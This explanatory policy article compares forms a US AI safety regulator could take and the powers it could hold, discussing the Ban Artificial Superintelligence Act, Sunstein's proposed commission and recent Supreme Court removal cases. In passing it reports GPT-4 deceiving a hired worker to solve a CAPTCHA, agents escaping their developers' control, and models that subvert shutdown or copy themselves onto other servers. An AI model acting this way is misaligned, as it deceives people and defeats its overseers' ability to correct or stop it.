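# A Government Agency for AI Safety: Cabinet Department, Independent Commission or Office with Enforcement Powers

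## What an AI oversight agency does and the forms it can take

An AI oversight agency is a public body that checks the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them. Depending on its legal powers, it may collect reports, run tests, inspect a company's work or forbid a release. It usually oversees frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, though each law or bill defines the term differently. The European Union and Britain already have such agencies. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models, but Congress has not created a regulator for them.

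There are now many proposals for an AI oversight agency. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator modeled on Finra, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Two months later, in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein urged the country to set up a commission at once. Bills before Congress propose options ranging from licensed private auditors to a new cabinet department. The proposals differ mainly in who controls the body and what it may order a developer to do.

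### Why a separate body

Developers learn most of what is known about a frontier model before anyone else does. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, points out that the people building the technology understand it best and are also giving the loudest warnings. A government without its own technical staff cannot judge either the warnings or the reassurances. OpenAI made nearly all the decisions about testing and releasing GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described more than six months of testing and adjustment involving outside experts whom OpenAI had brought in. Altman also told senators in person that the company decided what standards the model had to meet, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

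The possible harm may also be too large and too quick for the usual corrections, in which buyers avoid bad sellers, injured customers sue, and products improve. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) argues that these corrections work too slowly for a system whose failures are rare but severe, such as one that keeps a power grid running. Tutt, then a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, took as his model the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before Americans can buy them.

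Ordinary law acts after the damage, and Tutt doubts that it would work well even then. A court would have to decide whether an algorithm's harmful decision was a fault, since a self-driving car may cause a small collision to avoid a worse one. It would also have to find the cause, which could be the code, the training data or bad luck. Then it would have to divide the blame among the company that wrote the algorithm, the firm that sold the data and the customer who altered the product.

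The history of the FDA is Tutt's main evidence. In 1937 a Tennessee drug maker dissolved an antibacterial in diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, and did not test the mixture for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, many of them children, before the FDA could track down the remaining stock. In 1938 Congress gave the agency the power to review drugs before sale. The agency used that power after 1960 to hold up the sedative thalidomide for a year, during which the drug was linked to birth defects. Thalidomide disabled thousands of children worldwide, but only a handful in the United States.

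AI oversight is only partly comparable to the FDA's approval of drugs. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, and researchers can count cures and side effects for that use in a clinical trial. A frontier model has no single use, so an examiner must first decide which dangers to look for.

At the 2023 hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed creating a new agency. She argued that government should regulate particular uses of AI, and that existing regulators could do this in their own fields without the delay of setting up another body. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lack the money and many of the legal powers to do so. Tutt had already given a different answer in 2017, arguing that if one algorithm can both drive a car and fly an aeroplane, two regulators will judge it by two sets of rules and neither will learn from the other. General-purpose models have since made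 that argument stronger.

The AI Now Institute, a research group, worries that FDA-style approval could decline into "check-box certification" and lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it should control. Tutt concedes this risk but accepts it, arguing that the likelier alternative is "incoherence and inaction". The risk is still real because developers hold the information and employ many of the experts, which is also why people want an agency in the first place.

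### Three institutional forms

An American agency can take one of three main forms, which differ in who appoints its head, who can dismiss that person and who funds the agency.

A cabinet department is a top-level ministry, such as Energy or Commerce. The President nominates its head and the Senate confirms them, a rule that the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies: Who Makes the Call?* traces to the Constitution. The President can dismiss the head at will. Only Congress can create a department, and it funds the department through appropriations, the laws that allot public money. Congress can tie the money to a particular task, and the executive branch generally may not then give the funds to someone else. The Environmental Protection Agency is not a cabinet department but works in much the same way, with a single head whom the President can remove.

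An independent agency is a body whose leaders can be dismissed only for causes stated in law. The classic example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces some 80 statutes on business conduct. The President appoints its five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and each serves for seven years, longer than a presidential term. The original statute allowed the President to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which did not include disagreement over policy. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now precarious, though not at the Federal Reserve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

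Congress can also give an agency financial independence by making it self-funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* cites the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as an example. Self-funding shields an agency from Congress but not from the President.

The most modest form is an office inside an existing department. In the simplest case, the department's secretary can appoint and dismiss the head of the office and funds it from the department's budget. CAISI is one example. Such offices are quick to set up because department heads have general authority to manage their departments and can often delegate their own duties to subordinates. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies: Structure and Delegations of Authority* (2025) describes how a secretary of health, education and welfare created a new office in 1977 by combining these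 two powers.

They are also easy to move. The secretary of homeland security shifted the Federal Air Marshal Service from one branch of the department to another in 2003 and back again in 2005. A body founded by Congress is harder to abolish. When the Nixon administration tried to close the Office of Economic Opportunity in 1973, a federal court stopped it. Creating an office also does not give a secretary new powers. A secretary can open a testing centre by internal order but cannot make AI developers apply for permission to release a model unless an existing statute allows it.

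### The ladder of powers

The powers an agency might hold, from weakest to strongest, are receiving reports, testing models, auditing companies, ordering corrections, suspending a model, requiring a license to release one, and requiring a license to train one.

An agency that only receives reports learns what developers choose or are required to tell it. Tutt, borrowing from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, notes that disclosures can differ in how detailed they are, who sees them and how soon. They range from a cursory summary that a few outside experts read years later to full technical detail released to the public immediately.

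Testing gives the agency its own evidence. A pre-deployment test evaluates a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its release. For example, before GPT-4 came out, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examined whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously. OpenAI had arranged the test voluntarily, and no regulator was prepared to act on the result. An audit examines the company, checking whether its staff ran the tests they reported, who approved the release, and how well the company guards the model against theft.

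Reports, tests and audits leave the decision with the developer, but an order to correct a fault requires the company to add a safeguard or withdraw a feature by a set date. Suspension goes further and takes the whole model out of use. An agency usually does this through an emergency order, a temporary command to suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent danger. The AI researcher Gary Marcus asked for something close to this at the 2023 hearing, where he proposed an agency that would monitor models after release and have authority to "call things back". An agency can recall a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, the agency cannot recall the copies.

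A licence is official permission to do something that would be illegal without it. Licensing shifts the burden of proof from officials, who must find a danger before they suspend a model, to the applicant, who must satisfy the officials. If the agency cannot decide, the product stays off the market. Tutt suggested that the maker of a self-driving system might have to prove, with 95 per cent statistical confidence, that the system would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle miles, a figure based on the American road record for 2012. A new general-purpose model has no such record to compare with, so its examiners would have to rely on tests of separate abilities and use their judgement for the rest.

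Licensing training requires developers to get permission even earlier. It is one kind of scaling gate, a point at which a developer must stop and meet a condition or get permission before training a larger or more capable model. For example, a rule could bar companies from starting a training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations without a government permit. Altman suggested something similar in his written testimony, which proposed licensing or registration for the "development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities.

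Such a gate is hard to apply because nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not yet exist. Lawmakers can instead use a compute threshold, which covers a model once its training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, often 10^26. Developers can estimate in advance how many operations training will take, but the count is a rough guide to danger because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

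An agency's form does not determine its powers. Sunstein writes that an AI commission could be "relatively weak" or "extraordinarily powerful", and existing agencies vary in the same way. The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a separate body, but both issue licenses, the FDA for drugs and the commission for reactors. The National Transportation Safety Board is also separate, but it can only investigate accidents and recommend changes.

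Politically, the two choices do affect each other. The power to dismiss the head of an office that collects reports gives a President little, but the power to dismiss the head of a licensing agency gives a President a say in which companies may sell their products. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. Congress may also be reluctant to give such a regulator broad powers. In *Slaughter*, both Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given commissions such broad powers if it had known that Presidents could dismiss their members at will.

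### History: the proposals of 2017 to 2023

Proposals for a dedicated regulator predate the chatbots that made the idea popular. The law professor Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014, and Tutt's 2017 article widened the subject from robots to algorithms in general. Tutt suggested that an agency might sort algorithms into five types, from fixed sets of instructions to systems capable of improving themselves, and leave the great majority alone. For the opaque and dangerous ones, it could set standards, require disclosure or, at its strictest, demand approval before sale. Tutt then considered what kind of agency should hold these powers. The article leaned towards one modelled on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, with a single director whom the President could not freely dismiss, but noted that an appeals court had just held that arrangement unconstitutional.

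The proposal reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Altman, Marcus and Montgomery appeared before a Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, and Altman, OpenAI's chief, proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away, along with pre-deployment tests and independent audits. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence, and Marcus cited the FDA as a model. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a one-page plan, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2023). Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body, and their licences would depend on risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. The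 plan called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff but did not specify who would appoint its head or could dismiss them. Altman later became less enthusiastic, telling the Senate in May 2025 that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Hawley persisted, and in September 2025 he backed a bill for a testing programme under the Energy Secretary (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

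### The example model

Existing and proposed rules differ in what they cover, and a hypothetical model makes them easier to compare. Its developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and has spent $15 billion on AI over three years. The company trained the model with 2×10^26 operations, twice the common compute threshold, and has used it internally for two months. In its own tests, the company found that the model can attack computer networks unaided. The company plans to release the model in 30 days.

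Revenue and spending matter because some rules exempt smaller firms. The two months count as internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it. Rules that apply only from release don't cover this period, although a model that can break into networks could do so from the developer's own machines. The 30 days leave outsiders little time compared with the more than six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4.

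An agency that could only receive reports might learn of the test result before the release date but could not delay the release. A testing office could check the result itself. Officials with the power to suspend a release could stop it if they acted within the month. A licensing agency could take longer, since the developer would have to wait for its decision. A scaling gate at 10^26 operations would have stopped the company before the training run, when nobody yet knew what the model would be able to do.

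## A cabinet department: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching of the American bills would give a single new cabinet department, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, almost every power on that ladder. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that outdoes people at most mental work, and halt work on other advanced AI until the department had written safety rules. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

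The sponsors say they are holding companies to promises already made. In a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they point out that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop developing technology they could not operate safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. All three had recently acknowledged that AI agents had escaped their control, but the sponsors say none had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise.

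### From the pause to the final approval

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* that the pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. This threshold is a tenth of the more common 10^26. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2×10^25 operations, so the pause would apply even to new models the size of 2023's best. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of the medical breakthroughs the technology could bring. Most specialised medical models fall far below the threshold, but researchers who rely on general-purpose models would be limited to existing ones.

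The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. American companies normally get their charters from a state, so requiring a federal one would let the department itself withhold or cancel a company's charter.

A chartered company would then have to submit a plan before developing each model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The word "final" implies that the department would also judge the plan. If so, the review of the plan would be a scaling gate, and the final approval would be a licence to release the model. The department would write the rules for both, so a company could not tell from the statute alone what it had to prove.

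Between and after the reviews, the department would monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of any it found. Sanders and Casar's official summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks as two examples. Removal is difficult because a model trained to refuse a request usually keeps the underlying ability, and a modest amount of retraining can make it usable again. An inspector would therefore have to try to restore the capability before certifying that it had gone. If the department judged a model to be superintelligent, it would supervise the model's destruction.

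An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. The summary gives the board no vote on approvals, so the secretary could overrule it.

A company that violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The summary lists no fines, so the department would have little to use against a company that filed a plan late or left a bad result out of it, except the threat to withhold a charter or an approval.

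### Which models the ban would catch

With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence matters a great deal, and the sponsors have described it in several ways. The summary of 3 September defines it as a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or one that somebody could easily modify to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

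The first test does not specify which humans a model should be compared with. Current models write software, translate between dozens of languages and answer medical examination questions at least as well as most trained people. Many models already on sale match an average adult across a broad range of tasks, but far fewer match the best specialist in each field. The clause about easy modification widens the test further, because a developer can often improve a finished model considerably by giving it tools or a little extra training.

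OpenAI's Astra shows how much the wording matters. OpenAI released the model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, as Axios noted. That term usually means AI that matches human reasoning, so if Brockman was right, the definition of 3 September would have made Astra illegal.

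The text unveiled on 23 September appears to be narrower. Stan says its first test covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the Associated Press reporter Joey Cappelletti likewise writes of a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Under that wording, a system that only matches people would not be covered, so Astra might fall outside the ban. But someone would still have to list the domains and count them, and a model that equals people on average will already beat them in many.

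Casar has also described superintelligence in terms of human control. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he called it AI that "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". This test would pick out different models. It might exclude a brilliant model in a well-guarded data centre but would include a mediocre one that had copied itself onto other people's servers.

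The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a model's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Reports differ on what would happen to a model with one of these traits. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display them, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for.

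If the list is a ban, it would cover models that are years old. When the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its 2023 release, the model deceived a hired worker by claiming to have a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. A coding agent that rewrites its own instructions arguably already modifies its own functions.

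Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors could answer that this is the purpose of the bill, since Casar wants Congress to ban "AI systems too powerful to control" immediately. That answer works for a model that resists shutdown but works badly for one that can bluff at poker, and Congress would need to distinguish the two before making the banned traits grounds for a prison sentence. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. The threshold of 10^25 operations avoids this problem because a company can calculate whether it has crossed it.

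The objection is much weaker if a precursor only triggers supervised removal. The developer would then have to repair the model but could keep it, and only a finding of superintelligence would lead to its destruction. The department would have to distinguish precursors from superintelligence among the industry's most valuable products, so the bill should define the difference more precisely than the summary does.

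### The example model under the bill

The example model used 2×10^26 operations, twenty times the bill's threshold. If its developer had not yet begun training when the bill became law, the pause would have stopped the project. If the department was already running, the company would have needed a charter and had to submit a plan before training. In the plan, the company could have described the amount of computing, the security of the data centre and the tests to come, but not the model's ability to attack networks unaided, because nobody knew it would have one. The department could have refused the plan as too risky, or accepted it if the company agreed to stop and report if such an ability appeared.

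The Act is weaker on the two months of internal deployment. Final approval applies to public release, so the company could apparently have used the model on its own machines without approval. The department would have to rely on its monitoring, and its chances of learning about the network attacks within those two months would depend on how often inspectors looked and what the company had to report.

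Once the department knew that the model could attack networks, it would be dealing with a listed danger. The company could not release the model in 30 days as planned unless the department had approved it by then, and the summary sets no deadline for a decision. The department would probably order the company to remove the ability to attack networks. That would make the model less useful to legitimate customers, because security testers need the same skill when firms hire them to break into their own systems. The department could instead try to keep the skill and block its unauthorised use, but this would rely on safeguards that attackers will try to defeat.

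### The case for and against cabinet rank

Cabinet rank mostly affects whom the agency's head can deal with. A secretary of artificial intelligence could take a dispute straight to the President, while the head of CAISI has to go through the Commerce Department, whose secretary also has to promote American business. Rank would matter most when another department disagreed with the regulator. For example, the Defense Department buys frontier models and might want one that the regulator had held back. The bill also requires the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad, and a secretary would enter those talks as an equal. A department would also submit its own budget request instead of competing for money with a parent department's other offices.

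In 1996 President Clinton gave cabinet rank to the director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which responds to disasters. In 2003 the agency became part of the Department of Homeland Security, and its head lost direct access to the President. After failures in the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress made the head of FEMA the President's principal adviser on emergencies and let the President bring that person into the cabinet during a disaster. Congress evidently thought that access had mattered. FEMA's director also held cabinet rank without the agency becoming a department, which weakens the case for creating one.

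The main argument against a department is political control. The President could dismiss the secretary at will, and under this bill could use that power to influence how long the pause lasts. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A secretary who shared that view could end the pause quickly by issuing short, permissive rules. A President who wanted to prolong the pause could leave posts empty, since it runs until the department is fully staffed. A hostile Senate could also prolong it by refusing to confirm a secretary. Once the department was running, a President could press it to grant a charter to a friendly company or deny one to a critic. But *Trump v. Slaughter* has made a new commission a less attractive alternative, because its members might have no better protection from dismissal.

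The other argument is about how long a department takes to build. The largest test is the Department of Homeland Security, the most recent cabinet department. The legal part was fast for such a large reorganisation. President George W. Bush proposed the department in June 2002, nine months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and signed the law that November. The department opened in January 2003, and by March it had taken in most of its 22 agencies, with about 170,000 staff.

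The rest was slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, put the new department on its list of high-risk programmes in January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved. It warned that even simpler mergers can take five to seven years. In August 2007 it compared the department's record with 171 expectations drawn largely from laws and presidential orders. The department had generally met 78 and generally failed to meet 83, and GAO could not yet judge the other 10. Staff management and information technology management were among the weakest areas. In 2013 GAO kept the department on the list but narrowed the warning to its management.

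An AI department would avoid some of this trouble because it would start with few existing offices to merge, whereas Homeland Security had to combine 22 sets of payrolls, computer systems and habits. But it would have a harder time hiring. It would need examiners who understand frontier models, and the companies it regulated would offer the same few thousand specialists much higher salaries.

The Coast Guard kept patrolling and customs officers kept inspecting cargo while Homeland Security sorted out its management, but under the Sanders and Casar bill, new development above the threshold would stop until the new department was complete. If the department took as long to settle as GAO expected of Homeland Security, the temporary pause would last into the 2030s. The sponsors may not mind, but a company or senator who accepts a pause of a few months might well refuse one that long. Congress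 could reduce this risk by ending the pause once the rules are in force and a stated minimum number of examiners are at work, and by having an existing office such as CAISI do the department's job in the meantime.

### Supporters, critics and the problem of China

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Cappelletti reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. A petition by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, asks the public to lobby for the bill, which it lists as H.R. 10538 and S. 5493.

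Public support may be wider. On 10 September, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported the poll result almost two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the full bill. The respondents were therefore judging an outline and could hardly have weighed the threshold, the charters or the conditions for ending the pause.

Some people who worry about superintelligence have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". An earlier statement, from October 2025, also called for a ban, and its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It asked for a ban on developing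 AI "vastly more capable than humans" until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely. The bill's ban is permanent and starts at a lower level of ability, so signing the statement does not imply support for the bill.

Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

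The most serious objection is that an American pause would let China catch up. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He replied that voluntary commitments based on each company's tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument against leaving safety to the companies, but it does not address what a foreign rival would do during a pause.

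Sanders addressed the point more directly, recalling that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In his interview, Casar also cited the Cold War and proposed a ban at home while the country pursued agreements abroad. The history only partly supports them. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles, but the United States had begun stationing its own in Europe four years earlier and gave them up only in exchange for the Soviet ones. A better precedent for going first is President Nixon's decision in 1969 to renounce biological weapons, which helped bring about an international ban in 1972. The Soviet Union signed that ban but secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

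Any agreement would therefore need verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs. Because the two sides do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used. The Sanders and Casar bill directs the government to seek agreements and to use tools such as export controls, but the American pause would start without waiting for an agreement.

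How much that would hurt the United States depends on how long the pause lasted compared with the American lead. Trump told the United Nations that the country was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, it could stop for some months and still be ahead when work resumed, and its negotiators could offer to extend the pause in exchange for concessions. A five-year pause would probably outlast any lead, so the strength of this objection also depends on how quickly the government could build the new department.

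## An independent commission: Sunstein's proposal and the Supreme Court

Cass Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission would be easier to start than a new department, because nobody would have to stop work while it hired its staff. Sunstein, who under President Obama ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, set out the idea on 11 September 2026 in sixteen short notes. He proposes five members, including a chair, and ideally the President could not dismiss any of them at will.

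Congress might require a report on the risks of AI within 90 days of the commission's creation, perhaps with a classified version. The commission could investigate companies, require regular disclosures from them, make binding rules and impose civil penalties, which are fines for breaches that need not be crimes. It could also issue emergency rules and orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats". The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules, already has an exception for urgent cases, but Sunstein would prefer Congress to grant the emergency power explicitly.

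The commission would generally have to weigh costs and benefits before making a rule, which is hard when the benefit is avoiding a disaster that may never happen. It could work out how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. If a testing rule cost the industry $1 billion a year and the disaster would cost $500 billion, the rule would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of disaster by one in 500. Officials would still have to judge whether the rule would reduce the risk by that much.

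Sunstein leaves licensing and funding by AI companies open, writing "This is not clear" beside both. Licensing matters more because it would shift the burden of proof from the commission to the developer. His notes also set no threshold for which models the commission would cover, and he says only that courts should "probably" review emergency orders.

### Five heads or one

Sunstein favours having several members lead the agency because they deliberate more and bring more perspectives. A single director could ignore the biologist and the computer security expert on staff, but commissioners with those backgrounds would have votes and could publish dissents. If their five-year terms were staggered so that one ended each year, a new President would normally not appoint a majority until the third year. Rules would then change more slowly after an election, and commissioners would have less reason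 to clear a popular product just before one.

A commission's drawbacks are delay, deadlock and blurred responsibility. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", a passage the Supreme Court quoted in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The FTC had two Republicans and two Democrats for several weeks in early 2025, after its former chair resigned. On an AI commission, a tied vote on a license would keep the model off the market, but a tie on an emergency order would leave a dangerous model in use. Congress could let the chair suspend a model for a few days without a vote and require a majority to extend the suspension.

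### How Presidents regained the power to dismiss

Staggered terms achieve little if the President can end them early. The Constitution describes how senior officials are appointed but, apart from impeachment, does not mention their dismissal. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld President Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster without the Senate consent that a statute required. The Court reasoned that a President responsible for carrying out the laws must be able to remove the people who help him do so.

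Nine years later the Court made an exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, without citing any of the causes listed in the statute. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled against Roosevelt because it thought the FTC's work was mostly like that of a legislature or a court and involved no executive power. Congress relied on that reasoning when it protected the heads of dozens of later agencies from dismissal without cause.

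The Court began to retreat from this position in the 1980s. In 1988 it remarked that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it struck down the removal protection of the bureau's single director. As Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains, the Court extended that ruling to the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency in 2021 but did not overrule the 1935 decision. A commission with several members therefore still seemed the safest way to keep an agency independent.

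*Slaughter* removed that option for most regulators. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. It classified three of the FTC's powers as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against businesses, and suing in federal court. Sunstein's commission would make rules and impose penalties, so it would almost certainly fall under the ruling. He calls it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress could still make the commission independent.

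The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, kept its protection. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court refused to let Trump remove the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook while her case continued. The majority reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, which were free of full presidential control. Because this exception rests on history, it may not cover an AI commission, which has no eighteenth-century predecessor. Supporters of a commission could still argue that political interference with model approvals is just as dangerous as interference with interest rates.

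The Court left room for bodies that exercise no executive power. It mentioned powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that merely assist Congress. Congress could try giving Sunstein's risk report and fact-finding to a protected body and leaving rules, penalties and emergency orders to an agency under the President. The protected body could publish findings the President disliked, but it would probably need another agency to take a company to court for refusing to answer its questions.

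### What dismissal does in practice

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with four years left in his term. The dismissal email gave no cause. Three weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the commission to license reactors faster. By the end of July another commissioner had resigned and only three of the five seats were filled, the minimum for a vote. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the dissenters in *Slaughter* listed this commission among the agencies whose heads a President could now remove without cause.

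It is hard to prove that Hanson's dismissal changed any particular licensing decision. But the remaining members now know that they could be fired for an unwelcome vote, and a President can exploit that fear without giving an order. An AI commissioner would be in the same position when deciding whether to hold back a model that the White House wanted on sale.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how much further a President can go. After *Seila Law*, President Biden obtained the resignation of the bureau's director on the day he took office in 2021. Trump dismissed Biden's choice in February 2025. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting head, told staff to stop nearly all their work and declined to draw the bureau's next instalment of money. The administration then tried to cut the staff from about 1,700 to roughly 200, although Congress had not repealed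 the bureau's powers. Courts blocked or delayed parts of the plan. Supporters of presidential control could argue that voters chose Trump and should get the regulation they voted for, which is a fair argument about priorities but a weaker defence of shutting down work that a statute requires.

### Fines and juries

Sunstein would let the commission impose civil penalties "subject to judicial review", in which a judge ordinarily checks the agency's decision for errors. That may not satisfy the Seventh Amendment. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine people for fraud through its own in-house judges, because the amendment guarantees a jury in such cases.

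A Supreme Court decision from June 2026 offers a way to keep the penalties. The Federal Communications Commission had fined AT&T about $57 million over its handling of customers' location data, and AT&T argued that it should have had a jury. The Court ruled for the agency, eight to one, in a decision that the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls a significant sequel to *Jarkesy*. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026), an agency may decide that a company broke the law and name a penalty, as long as the company need not pay until a jury has heard the case afresh. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* notes that the majority relied partly on an explicit right to a jury in the communications statute.

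Congress could copy that arrangement for AI. The commission would announce its findings and the penalty, and a developer that disagreed could refuse to pay and wait for the government to sue. The order would have to make that choice clear. Justice Thomas dissented because AT&T and Verizon had paid in the good-faith belief that they had to. A rich company could, however, delay payment for years.

### Vague mandates

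A commission can also lose in court because Congress did not clearly give it the power it used. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) they must decide the meaning for themselves. The major questions doctrine also requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from treating the phrase "best system of emission reduction" as authority to move electricity generation away from coal.

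Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to a system for approving AI models, given that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They think no existing agency has the authority to run such a system, and they propose that Congress write the power into a statute. The statute need not list every policy, but it must plainly cover the strongest ones, such as forbidding a developer to publish a model. Sunstein's emergency clause would be safer if it named the orders the commission could give, such as suspending a model or cutting off its access to the internet.

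Even with clear authority, the commission would be slow to issue rules. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. These steps can take up to eight months in total, not including the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments. Independent commissions used to be exempt from the White House reviews, but Trump extended the reviews to most commissions in February 2025. Congress could exempt the AI commission. The "good cause" exception lets an agency skip public comment in urgent cases, but a court may later decide that the case was not urgent.

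### Free speech and model weights

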